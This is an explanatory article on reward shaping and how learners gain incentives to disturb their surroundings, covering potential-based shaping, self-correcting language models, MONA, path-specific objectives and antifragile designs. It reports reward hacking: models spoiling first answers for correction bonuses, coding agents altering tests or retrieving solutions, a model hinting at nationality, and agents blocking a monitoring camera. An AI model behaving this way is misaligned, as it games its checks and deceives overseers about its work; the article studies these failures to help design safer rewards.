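| All steps, forever | | −1 | | −1 |

The 0.81 that the robot gains by collecting at step 2 cancels the 0.81 it loses by dumping at step 3. The same cancellation happens for every state on every path. When the agent arrives in a state, it gains that state's potential multiplied by γ. When it leaves one step later, it loses the potential, but the extra step of discounting multiplies that loss by γ too. The only loss left over is from leaving the starting state, because the agent gained nothing for arriving there. Any robot that starts on a clean floor and runs forever therefore gets a total bonus of −1, whatever it does, so the bonus can't change which policy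 is best.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, applies it to a simplified bicycle. Every step has a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle earns more by repeating this round trip than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back also loses 3, and the round trip earns −2.

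Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy score highest, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

A potential-based bonus penalizes the agent for damage no matter who causes it. If the wind blows dirt into the room, the robot still loses 1. This doesn't distort its choices, because the gains and losses still cancel along any path. People would find such a scheme harder to accept. A fire crew fined for every fire in its district would lose money over fires started by lightning or other people's cigarettes, and would need a salary large enough to cover the fines.

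### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem means that the bonus preserves the incentives of the designer's original reward, even a bad one. If the robot still earns 1 for each pile it collects, adding the bonus reduces the value of the loop from 4.7 to 3.7 and that of staying clean from 0 to −1, so the loop is still worth 4.7 more.

The bonus also isn't enough on its own. If the floor starts dirty, every policy gets a total bonus of 0, even one that leaves the dirt where it is. The robot needs a main reward that favours a clean floor, as Russell and Norvig recommended. If the robot earns 1 for every step that ends with the floor clean, keeping it clean is worth 10 and the loop is worth 4.7. The bonus then lowers both values by 1.

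This assumes the designer can tell whether the floor is clean. Dharna and colleagues mention that a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets. If the potential were based on visible clutter, hiding objects would earn the robot the same reward as putting them away properly.

If a shift ends after a fixed number of steps, the robot also earns extra reward for finishing on a clean floor. The potential of the last state is added when the robot arrives but never subtracted, because the robot doesn't leave that state. Designers can avoid this by setting the potential at the end of the shift to zero.

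Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out that the original guarantee applies to a single agent in a Markov decision process, where the current state and action determine the chances of what happens next. The potential must also depend only on the current state, so the original theorem doesn't cover a reward for surprise, which depends on what the agent has already seen. Lidayan and colleagues derive their limit on curiosity bonuses by extending potentials to the agent's whole history.

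The theorem also doesn't determine how a program behaves while it is still learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting the program with different estimates of what each action will earn. A poorly chosen potential can therefore mislead the program for a long time, even though the best policy hasn't changed.

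### Language models that correct their own answers

Developers train some language models to improve on their first answers. If the reward depends on the improvement, a model can increase its reward by making its first answer worse.

One such method, SCoRe, comes from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, describe the version they used for comparison with their own method. The model answers a question, receives a warning that there may be an error, and answers again. In the second stage of training, each correct answer earns 1, and the second answer also earns 10 times the difference between its score and the first answer's score. The total reward for both answers is then:

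| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

A model that can answer correctly both times could earn 11 instead of 2 by answering incorrectly first and then correcting itself. The bonus looks like a difference between potentials, but it omits the move from no answer to a correct first answer, which should also earn 10. With that bonus included, two correct answers would earn 12 and a corrected mistake would still earn 11.

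Whether the model has a reason to spoil its first answer also depends on how training assigns credit. The 2024 experiments trained each attempt only on its own immediate reward, equivalent to a discount factor of 0. The first answer then gets no credit for the later bonus, so the model has no reason to spoil that answer. The researchers also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with a multiplier of 1 instead of 10. There too, the model would have had no reason to spoil its first answer, since a corrected mistake would have been worth 1.6 and two right answers 1.8. The resulting model didn't learn to correct itself.

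In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, a model answers, argues against its answer, judges the argument and then answers again. They warn that rewarding a model for correcting a flawed answer encourages it to make the answer worse first, and they add, "The exploit is real and has been observed in this codebase." This is the closest evidence from a language model, but it is thin because their appendix on the problem contains neither an example nor any indication of how often it happened.

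The final reward gives a model little reason to spoil its first answer on purpose. A model that is right throughout and judges the objection correctly earns 2.4. It also earns 2.4 if its first answer and the objection are both wrong, but it judges the objection correctly and then finds the right answer. If the objection supplies the right answer, the model earns only 1.4. Spoiling the first answer therefore earns at most as much as being right throughout, and the model may fail to recover.

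Average first-answer accuracy rose during training from 53.3% to 55.6% for one model and from 27.0% to 36.9% for another. If the models had spoiled many of their first answers, accuracy should have fallen, though a model could spoil a few answers while improving many others.

Other recent designs differ in how well they guard against the same loop. *M3-AD* (2026) gives a model that inspects industrial products a reflection bonus only if reflecting turns a wrong judgement into a right one. It penalises the model for turning a right judgement into a wrong one and for reflecting without improving. On its own, the bonus still rewards the model more for correcting a wrong first judgement than for being right from the start.

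*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) starts with a reward equal to the change in an answer's score, so a drop loses as much as an equal rise gains. A model that stays right would then earn nothing, so the final reward averages the change with the new score. Over two rounds, staying right earns a total of 1, while becoming wrong and then right again earns 0.5.

*MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code for graphics chips, instead combines the score of the first attempt with the best score from any attempt. A worse first attempt can never raise that total.

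Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then revise that code. They considered a bonus for improving on the first version, but got their best results by calculating the reward only from the final version. In the first stage of training, they kept the first version fixed and trained the model only on its revisions, so that stage could not directly reward a bad first version.

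Language models have also learned something like the firefighters' false alarms. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique answers and rewarded for covering the points that human critics had made. The model learned to produce too many critiques. With a revised reward, it eventually began repeating identical ones. It could raise its reward just by reporting more problems, so it didn't make the answers any worse.

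### Coding agents

There appears to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 of a coding agent planting faults in software to earn a reward for fixing them. Coding agents do cheat in other ways, but this cheat would not help them under the usual training design.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the standard exercise. The developers take a real fault that someone has already fixed, restore the software to its state before the fix, and ask the agent to repair it. Hidden tests, which fail before the repair and pass after it, determine the reward. The agent would earn nothing extra by introducing a second fault and removing it, so it can't influence how many faults it is rewarded for repairing.

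Agents can instead get the reward by altering or deleting tests, writing code that works only for the test cases, or finding the original repair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that agents retrieved material containing the solution in 4.32% of attempts. Of these attempts, 72.34% passed the tests, about 12 percentage points above the baseline.

The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do if it were rewarded for each fault it fixed in a program it also wrote. If each fix earned 1, writing a feature with five faults and then repairing them would earn 5, while writing it correctly would earn nothing. Subtracting 1 for each fault the agent introduced would cancel the gain, but only if someone noticed the faults it introduced but never fixed, since otherwise the agent could report only the easy ones.

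## Whether a learner finds out that it can change its surroundings

A program that received a reward of 1 for each fault it fixed could earn more by writing faulty code first, but only if it discovered this. It might never try, or it might try once, get a bad result and give up. Designers sometimes expect a learner to leave its surroundings alone because its training should never show it that disturbing them would increase its reward.

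### Two diagrams

Whether there is anything to discover depends on what causes what, which Everitt and colleagues draw as arrows. Suppose a weather forecaster earns more when her forecasts are more accurate:

- forecast → accuracy → pay
- storms → accuracy → pay

Calm weather is easier to predict, so she would gain from being able to control the storms. But no arrow runs from her forecast to the storms, so she has no control incentive over them. A trader who owns options, and who trades enough to move the price, is in a different position:

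- trades → price swings → profit
- trades → trading costs → profit

A control incentive requires a path from the decision, through the disorder, to the reward, and this diagram has one. Everitt and colleagues proved that any diagram with such a path can produce the incentive, given suitable numbers. The incentive may still be absent here, because the trading costs may exceed what the swings bring in. The diagram also doesn't show whether the agent would want wider or narrower swings. Someone who had sold the options would have the same diagram but would want narrower ones.

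A causal arrow from a prediction to its outcome is easy to overlook. If the forecaster's employer pays her for predicting storm damage, and people board up their windows when she warns them, her forecasts affect the damage. Krueger and colleagues give the similar example of a system that warns drivers of collisions and so prevents the crashes it predicts. In practice, data usually change partly because of the learner and partly for other reasons. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study when common methods such as repeated retraining can keep up with both kinds of change.

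### Why a learner may miss the incentive

Disturbing something usually takes effort before it brings a reward, so a learner finds out about the effort first. If the reward comes ten steps later, the learner has taken nine other actions in the meantime and may need many repetitions to work out which action earned it.

A learner may not get those repetitions. If it picks an action at random from ten options on one step in ten, it tries any particular unpromising action about once in 100 steps, and a particular sequence of three such actions about once in a million. The planning algorithms that created price bubbles relied less on chance because they could predict how other traders would react.

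### The hot stove effect

Early bad luck can also discourage a learner from trying an option again. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. They called this the hot stove effect, after the idea that someone who has burned a hand on a hot stove may avoid cold ones too. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that learners discover when they have overestimated an option because they keep choosing it, but they stop choosing options they underestimate and so never find out.

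Suppose that leaving a market alone earns 0, while disturbing it either gains 6 or loses 4 with equal chance, for an average gain of 1. A learner disturbs the market once and continues unless its average result falls below 0. Half of such learners lose 4 on the first attempt and never try again. About half of the others stop later, when further losses bring their average below 0. In total, about 75% permanently stop disturbing the market, even though doing so earns more on average than leaving it alone.

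The bias remains even if a learner tries an option less often after bad results rather than abandoning it. In Denrell's example, an option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner sees two results, then collects ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it isn't. Its final estimate is −0.141 on average. If the standard deviation is 5, the error is five times as large. The bias disappears with enough further results.

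Learning programs can also come to avoid the more variable action. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied programs that follow a common rule, usually taking the action that looks best so far and sometimes taking a random one. When two actions had the same average reward, these programs came to choose the less variable one under a wide range of conditions. For a time, they could choose it more often even when the more variable action had a higher average reward.

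This bias could keep a learner from creating disorder it would profit from. It probably explains why Yang's fast-learning traders attacked the currency less readily than the slow ones when signals were noisy. Denrell and March found that slower learning weakens the bias, but also makes learners persist longer with bad options.

But the hot stove effect would be a poor safeguard. It also makes learners reject useful risks, so designers have good reason to correct it. Haupt and Narayanan describe two corrections. One weights each result according to how likely the learner was to choose that action. The other gives the learner optimistic estimates of actions it has seldom tried. An optimistic learner keeps testing unfamiliar actions, which may include disturbing its surroundings.

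### A game against one's own past

A discount factor of 0 ought to stop a learner from changing its surroundings for the sake of later reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous action. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

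Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A program that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should still defect, because defecting gives a higher reward in the current round whatever it did before. If the learner mostly cooperated, the researchers concluded that its training had revealed the incentive they meant to hide.

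With an ordinary learning method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, the programs almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacements, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the reward and discount factor had not changed.

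Selection can favour cooperation because it depends on results over a longer period than each program's own learning does. A program that has cooperated throughout an interval enters the last round, on which selection is based, in a better position. Cooperation also appeared when the researchers replaced selection with a second learning process that maximised reward over several rounds, but not when that process covered only one round.

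Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected programs after every round. A program that switches to defecting earns 0.5 the first time, so selection may copy it. After that it earns −0.5 a round while the cooperators earn 0, so selection favours the cooperators. Cooperation is correlated with high reward because a program that cooperates now has probably cooperated before.

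Q-learning, the method behind many of the trading algorithms, can make the same mistake without selection. If a learner mostly repeats its last action, it records defection as earning −0.5 and cooperation as earning 0. In 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0, the learner cooperated most of the time. This result is more fragile, because the researchers had to start the learner in the favourable state with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

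The results were similar in the test where a predictor can stop one number from varying by predicting another badly. Learners did not discover this under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training. Those that discovered it made their surroundings less volatile, and volatility plays no part in the cooperation game. The tests are good evidence that a training method can lead a learner to discover a hidden way to change its surroundings. Whether the learner then creates or reduces disorder depends on its reward.

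### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A neural network learned to predict which article a user would click on. Showing users an article made them more interested in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The audience was therefore bound to change somewhat, and the experiment tested whether population-based training made it change more.

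The recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred rounds the users were usually all of one type. Like the predictor, the recommenders did better as their surroundings became less varied.

More accurate recommenders might change their users more even without an incentive to do so, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes in users when accuracy was above 60%, and with smaller changes when it was below that. Finding nothing wrong with a small or half-trained learner therefore doesn't rule out problems in a more capable one trained with the same reward.

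### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were learners, and moved each learner to another copy after every step. A learner that cooperated would give up the 0.5, but the next learner in that copy would get the benefit, so cooperating would not help it get selected.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both simple tests. The main exception was a group of ten learners that underwent selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures.

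Swapping didn't work in the simulated news service. The copies began with identical users but drifted apart, so that the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the experiment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Swapping slowed learning at first, and users' interests changed less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests changed more in the end. The three researchers also point out that each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

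Context swapping would be hard to use on a real trading program. A firm can copy a simulated market as often as it likes, but each share has only one real market. Moving programs between shares would help only if trades in one share did not affect the others.

### Objectives that ignore one path

Designers can instead change what the learner maximises. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it could easily do harm. One of their examples is an asset's market price, which may be illegal to influence deliberately. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

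To calculate the agent's reward, the designer estimates how the delicate variable would have developed if the agent had taken some default action, such as not trading. The reward is what the agent's actual actions would have earned if the variable had developed that way. Suppose a trader's options gain 100 if the price swings widely, and causing a swing costs 30. An ordinary objective gives the trader 70 for causing one. If the designer treats price swings as delicate, the trader gets −30. If news causes the swing, the trader gets 100 under either objective.

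The agent is therefore still exposed to disorder but no longer has a reason to cause it. In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way and earns 1, unless the person is already in the river, in which case it takes the short way. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short way.

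In the simulated news service, path-specific objectives reduced the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Everitt had earlier proposed a similar method, which rewards a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts for the original user.

The method removes a motive, but harm can still happen as a side effect. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests somewhat. The problem could be worse for a trader. Suppose an asset costs 100 and is worth 103, and each unit the trader buys raises the price by 1. An ordinary trader buys 3 units and stops, because a fourth would cost 103, which is all it is worth. If the designer treats the price as delicate, the trader's reward ignores its own effect on the price, so every extra unit appears to earn 3. The trader therefore keeps buying and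 moves the price further than an ordinary trader would.

The designer also needs a correct causal diagram and an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't generally provide that estimate over several steps. The designer also needs a simulator or further assumptions.

### Approval in place of foresight

Another approach leaves the learner able to change its surroundings but stops it from collecting later rewards for doing so. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximise only its reward for the current step. A purely short-sighted agent would be useless for most long tasks, so an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later, judging each action before seeing its results.

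An agent trained in the ordinary way has a control incentive over every state and reward that follows its action. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained with MONA has no control incentive over later states and rewards. It therefore has no reason to disturb its surroundings for a later gain, unless the overseer thinks the disturbance is a good idea. Potential-based shaping also adds a reward at each step, but it preserves the original incentives, whereas MONA is meant to change them.

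The MONA paper tests its method in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

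In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.

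The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is closest to an agent that disturbs its surroundings for later gain. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the researchers' released results. Agents trained in the ordinary way used this strategy in 91.5% of cases. Agents trained with MONA never did, and pushed in a single box as intended 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise over more steps, it began to block the camera again.

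Those agents had an overseer with perfect judgement. Heath replaced it with one that had learned from examples. The best of the new agents never blocked the camera, but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that rarely does the intended task may avoid cheating only because it hasn't learned how, so this is weak evidence that MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

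MONA's protection also depends on the overseer not rewarding results. In another version of the loan test, the overseer approved a summary if a fixed copy of the model then made a good decision from it. The agent again learned to hint at nationality. Similarly, an overseer who approved trades because a simulation showed that they led to profits could approve the first purchases in a bubble.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and that an agent trained with it would rarely find a good plan that its overseer couldn't recognise. They doubt that such an agent would have found the move AlphaGo played in Go that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought people could still detect and correct most cheating.

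MONA does not prevent disturbances that make money immediately, such as the currency attack in Yang's experiment. The cooperation game also suggests that a firm could undo MONA without noticing, by training many short-sighted trading programs and each month keeping only copies of the most profitable ones. The firm would then again be selecting for whatever had made money over the month.

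## Learning systems designed to gain from disruption or from their own variability

Path-specific objectives and MONA are meant to stop a learner from gaining by disturbing its surroundings. Other researchers want learning systems to benefit from disturbance, and some call their designs "antifragile," Taleb's word. Other designs reward a program for varied results, usually because someone will keep only the best one.

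### A traffic controller for bad days

In *Antifragile perimeter control*, Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) trained a program to manage traffic between a city centre and the area around it. Every three minutes, the program sets the share of waiting vehicles, between 10% and 90%, that may cross the boundary in each direction. As the number of vehicles in the centre rises to a critical level, they complete more trips in total. Above that level, they get in one another's way and complete fewer, until traffic stops.

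The program's reward has three parts. The first is the number of trips completed in both regions. The second, a damping term, penalises abrupt changes in the share of vehicles let through. The third, which Sun and colleagues call redundancy, penalises the program when a region becomes congested and rewards it when the region stops being congested. It also penalises approaching the critical number too quickly, so that the program leaves room for a surge.

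The program first trained on 50 simulated three-hour periods with ordinary traffic. Over the next 25 periods, the researchers steadily increased the disruption. In one version, they added as many as 12,000 vehicles to the traffic inside the centre, about a third of normal demand. In another, they reduced the centre's road capacity by up to 30%. They tested the program on each new level of disruption before training it on that level.

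Vehicles spent 27.6% less total time in the network than under an earlier learning controller at the highest demand, and 41.9% less at the greatest loss of capacity. Removing the redundancy term raised total time in the latter case by only about 3%, so most of that improvement must have come from the researchers' other changes, such as giving the program data on how fast the number of vehicles was rising or falling.

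#### Less fragile, by a doubtful measure

Sun and colleagues measured antifragility by the skewness of the total travel times over the 25 disrupted periods. Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, with distances measured in standard deviations. If equal steps in disruption produce times of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the skewness is zero, but with times of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 it is about 0.89, because each step adds more time than the last. A negative skewness would indicate antifragility.

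With growing demand, the new controller's skewness ended at 0.43, compared with 0.84 for the earlier one. With shrinking capacity, it ended at 0.54, while the other methods were near or above 1. Positive skewness indicates fragility by the researchers' measure, so the new controller is fragile, though less so than the other methods. The researchers call it relatively antifragile and doubt that any controller could make a road network fully antifragile.

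The skewness measure could also make a controller look less fragile because its network gridlocked sooner. Once traffic has stopped completely, further disruption adds to travel time at a steady rate instead of an accelerating one, and the skewness levels off or falls. In one test with random variation in the loss of capacity, the earlier controller ended with a skewness of 0.75, almost the same as the new controller's 0.73, partly because the earlier controller's network had already gridlocked.

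#### Could the controller gain from congestion?

The researchers chose the extra traffic and the lost capacity, and nothing the program did in one period changed the next, so it had no influence over the disruptions. But it could increase congestion by letting too many vehicles into the centre.

The main reward gives the program no reason to create disorder, because disorder lowers that reward. Congestion reduces completed trips, and the curve that relates trips to vehicles bends downward, so swings around the critical number of vehicles also reduce the average. The damping term doesn't depend on congestion.

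The redundancy term is more concerning because it rewards the program for clearing congestion that the program may have caused. Under potential-based shaping, the penalty for entering congestion would cancel that reward, but here it cancels only part of it. The size of each reward or penalty depends on how many trips the region gains or loses per vehicle, not on how many vehicles enter or leave. A program could therefore fill the centre in one step and incur one penalty, then empty it in ten small steps and collect ten rewards.

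Suppose that the centre completes 1,000 trips per step with 3,000 vehicles and 800 with 4,000, and that completions fall linearly between the two. Each extra vehicle then reduces completions by 0.2 trips per step. The researchers gave this part of the reward a weight of 0.01, so the program gains at most 0.002 each time. The whole loop is a very bad trade because it gains the program less than 0.02, while the centre completes 1,100 fewer trips than it would have if the program had held it at 3,000 vehicles.

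The city is protected by the redundancy term's small weight, not its form, so a programmer who rescaled the counts of vehicles and trips could make the loop more attractive without noticing. Sun and colleagues also tried weights 100 times as large, and total time at the worst disruption was then 22% higher than with no redundancy term. A large enough bonus clearly drew the program away from keeping traffic moving, though this doesn't prove that it was making congestion in order to clear it.

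### Definitions that reward improvement

Jin proposes a general definition of antifragility for programs that make a long series of decisions in changing surroundings. Regret is how much worse the program's decisions turn out than the best decisions it could have made at each stage. A program is antifragile by this definition if its regret grows more and more slowly as its surroundings become more variable. For example, if regret is the square root of variability, it is 10 when variability is 100 and 20 when variability is 400.

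Regret still rises with variability in this example, and it must do so under any version of the definition that covers unlimited variability. The definition requires regret to be a concave function of variability that never drops below zero. If such a function turned downward, it would keep falling at least as fast and eventually become negative. An antifragile program in Jin's sense therefore copes well with disorder, but if it were rewarded for low regret, it would still get more reward in a calm world.

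If a designer scored the program on regret per unit of variability, its motive would change. In the example, making its surroundings four times as variable lowers that ratio from 0.1 to 0.05, so the program could improve its score by causing the increase itself. Jin acknowledges that existing proofs appear to rule out antifragility, but points out that they rely on changes nobody can predict. The program could predict changes it caused, so they might also be unusually easy for it to handle.

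Jin imagines antifragile systems "proactively seeking out" stress, mainly virtual stress in simulations. He warns that deliberate stress can spread between connected systems and that the safe amount may be unknown. He also suggests that natural disturbances may already give a system plenty to learn from.

A later definition of antifragility depends more on change over time than on disorder. In *Position* (2025), Jin and Lee argue that AI safety needs an antifragile approach because a system that passes a fixed test can still face an attack nobody anticipated. They measure the gap between how well a system performs in the real world and how well the best possible policy would. The system is antifragile if the average gap falls over time and fragile if it rises.

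Suppose one system has gaps of 10, 5 and 5 in successive years, and another has a gap of 5 every year. The first system's average gap falls from 10 to 7.5 and then to 6.7, so it counts as antifragile under this definition. The second system's average stays at 5, so it does not, even though it did better in the first year and equally well afterwards. Designers who used this definition as a reward would be rewarding a poor start, as some have done with language models that correct their own answers. A system could also meet the definition in completely calm surroundings, just by learning.

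Jin and Lee propose that outside testers repeatedly attack a system to find its weaknesses, and that people then update it. They don't propose rewarding the system for gaining from disorder. They want most of the testing done in simulations or isolated copies, because large trials could disrupt systems that people are using. If a test is possible only on a live system, they call for users' consent and a fallback.

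### Switching drones and stressed language models

*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a drone that must avoid moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies its sensor readings. The drone has several policies, each trained against a different level of interference, and a second program learns which one to use. The researchers strengthen the attack in steps.

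The second program gets a higher reward for choosing a policy whose estimated value changes little under attack. The reward is the smallest change among all the policies divided by the change for the chosen policy. If the estimated values of two policies change by 2 and 4, choosing the second earns 0.5. An attack twice as strong might raise these changes to 4 and 8, but the reward would still be 0.5. A stronger attack therefore doesn't increase the reward by itself, so the program has no incentive to invite one.

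Panda and Guo call the system antifragile because they believe its performance improves over time under an unfamiliar attack. Their proof has a gap. They establish a lower limit on performance, show that the limit rises, and conclude that performance rises too, but performance could fall while staying above a rising limit. Even if the conclusion is right, the drone is only recovering toward its attack-free performance as it learns to deal with an attack.

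De la Chica and colleagues use the term "antifragility" even more loosely. They tested five teams of language models, each organized differently, for example as a debate, a group of specialists or several independent analysts. The teams answered questions about the risks facing a bank, then answered them again with contradictions, unnecessary detail, ambiguous references and out-of-date figures added. Answer quality fell by 32% to 35%, yet the researchers classed all five teams as "antifragility-compatible".

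The researchers based this label on a statistical estimate of how much stress each answer appeared to reflect. If the estimates were more spread out than the stress in the questions, they took this as a sign that a future system might learn from the variation. The team of independent analysts had the widest spread and the largest fall in quality. A wider spread didn't always come with a larger fall, though, since the debating team had the narrowest spread and the second-largest fall.

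Nothing in the experiment learned from stress or chose how much to face, so it doesn't show whether a learner would cause stress. But de la Chica and colleagues suggest that later systems could use the spread to choose their own training problems. A program rewarded for spread would then gain by finding whatever made the teams' answers most erratic. That might be useful in training, as long as nobody used the same reward on a team advising a real bank.

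### Breaking things on purpose

Software engineers create disorder to improve their systems. In chaos engineering, they shut down servers, delay messages or cut connections to test whether the rest of the system keeps working. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly switches off some of the company's servers, usually during working hours so that engineers can respond. Foresters similarly burn undergrowth on mild days to prevent worse fires in summer.

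These engineers cause disorder knowingly and expect to benefit, so all five premises hold. But the benefit comes from what they learn, which must be worth more than the damage. Suppose a test causes five minutes of disruption and may reveal a fault that would otherwise cause a two-hour outage. The test is worth running if it has a 10% chance of finding the fault, because it then prevents an average of 12 minutes of outage, but not if the chance is 3%, because the average falls to 3.6 minutes. As the engineers repair the faults they find, further tests become less valuable, so they have less reason to cause disruption.

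That restraint depends on how the company judges its engineers. If it paid them for each fault they found, they would have an incentive to keep testing after it stopped being worthwhile, and so would a learning program rewarded the same way. Engineers also usually limit how many users a test can affect and keep a way to stop it. A program that chose its own tests would need limits that it couldn't change.

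### Rewarding spread

Most reinforcement learning maximises the average total reward. Some designers replace the average with

(1/b) · log E[exp(bR)]

where R is the total reward, E is the average over everything that might happen, and b sets the program's attitude to risk. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, note that for b near zero this is approximately

mean + (b/2) × variance

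The program therefore seeks risk when b is positive and avoids it when b is negative. Suppose R is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so its mean and variance are both 1. With b = 0.1, the exact value is 1.0499 and the approximation gives 1.05. With b = 1, the exact value is 1.43 and the approximation gives 1.5. With b = −1, the exact value is 0.57.

The variation in R may come from the program's own random choices or from its surroundings, and the two affect its incentives differently. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) gives a separate formula for each source. Suppose b is 1 and a program can choose between an action worth 5 and an action worth 14. Tossing a coin between them scores about 13.3, which is far above the average of 9.5 but less than the 14 it would get by choosing the better action. A program with accurate estimates of what its actions are worth can't gain by choosing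 among them at random, however large b is.

Now suppose one action leads to a situation worth 10, and another leads to a situation worth 5 or 14 with equal chance, and the program can't choose which. An ordinary program takes the certain 10, but with b = 1 the uncertain action scores 13.3, so the program takes that instead. The objective therefore rewards only variability that the program can't resolve by choosing, though it seems to reward the program's own variability.

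The program may only be gambling when it takes the uncertain action. But if the action is uncertain because it makes the surroundings less stable, for example by switching off a safety system, the program has an incentive to cause disorder. It gains only from disorder that affects its reward, so unlike a curious agent, it would gain nothing from a television showing static.

The method a program uses to estimate this objective can change its incentives again. The exponential average is hard to calculate from samples, so Jonnalagadda and colleagues use a simpler expression. They show that once the program has an accurate model of its surroundings, this expression deducts an amount that grows with the unpredictability of the next situation. With a positive b, the program therefore undervalues unpredictable situations. With a negative b, which is supposed to make the program cautious, converting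 the result back into units of reward reverses the sign, so the program overvalues them. Jonnalagadda and colleagues calculate a limit on the error, but a designer who wanted caution would still need to check the error's direction.

### Keeping the best of ten

A program with an ordinary objective can benefit from variation in the quality of its work if somebody picks the best of its attempts. Suppose two programs write advertisements whose scores are normally distributed. The steady program's scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the erratic program's scores average 9 with a standard deviation of 3.

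| | One attempt | Best of two | Best of ten | Exponential objective, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady program | 10 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Erratic program | 9 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 13.5 |

The steady program is better on a single attempt. The erratic program is slightly better if the client can choose from two attempts, and better by about 2 if the client can choose from ten. The last column gives the same ranking, as would any b above 0.25 for these two programs.

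Selection has this effect because each attempt is like a call option. An attempt improves the result only if it beats all the others, and otherwise the client can ignore it without loss. The advantage depends on recognising the best attempt. A client who picked one of the ten at random would average 9 with the erratic program and 10 with the steady one.

### Training for success in k attempts

Developers of language models also often care about the best of several attempts, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model concentrate on a few similar solutions. The model's first answer is right more often, but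 pass@k may stop improving or fall below its level before training.

They trained models with the exponential objective and a positive b, applied to each question separately. This gives much more weight to questions the model usually gets wrong. Under ordinary training, a right answer to a question the model solves 10% of the time gets nine times as much weight as a right answer to one it solves 90% of the time. With b = 4, it gets about 70 times as much.

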